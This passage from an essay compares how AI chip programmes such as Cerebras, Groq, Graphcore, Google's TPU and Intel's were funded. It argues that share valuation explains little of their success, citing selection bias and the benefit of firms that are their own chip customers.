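| Cerebras | Investors, then one large customer | Over $4 billion, no profit | Survived and won large orders |
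| Groq | Investors | About $1 billion, no profit | Technology licensed to Nvidia |
| Graphcore | Investors | $2.8 billion, no profit | Sold at a loss to SoftBank |

A firm can build a successful AI chip without selling expensive shares, as Google did with the TPU. Ample cash doesn't guarantee success, as Intel's experience shows. Nor does a high valuation determine the outcome, since Cerebras and Graphcore had similar valuations before the market turned but very different results.

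The table can't show how much a high valuation improves a programme's chances. Two of the six cash-funded programmes clearly succeeded, but counting Maia as a success would raise the proportion from a third to a half. Intel had the lowest valuation relative to its profit and one of the worst results. That fits the popular claim, but its shares may have been cheap because investors correctly expected it to fall behind.

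Cash-rich firms such as Google and Amazon also have an advantage unrelated to funding. They need enormous numbers of chips themselves, so a working design has a buyer from the first day, whereas Graphcore had to persuade other companies to abandon Nvidia's software. The TPU might have succeeded just as well if investors had paid for it, provided that Google still used it.

Famous programmes are also unrepresentative, because each had enough money to start. The table leaves out firms that wanted their own chip but could not raise the first few hundred million dollars, and a higher share price would have mattered most to them.
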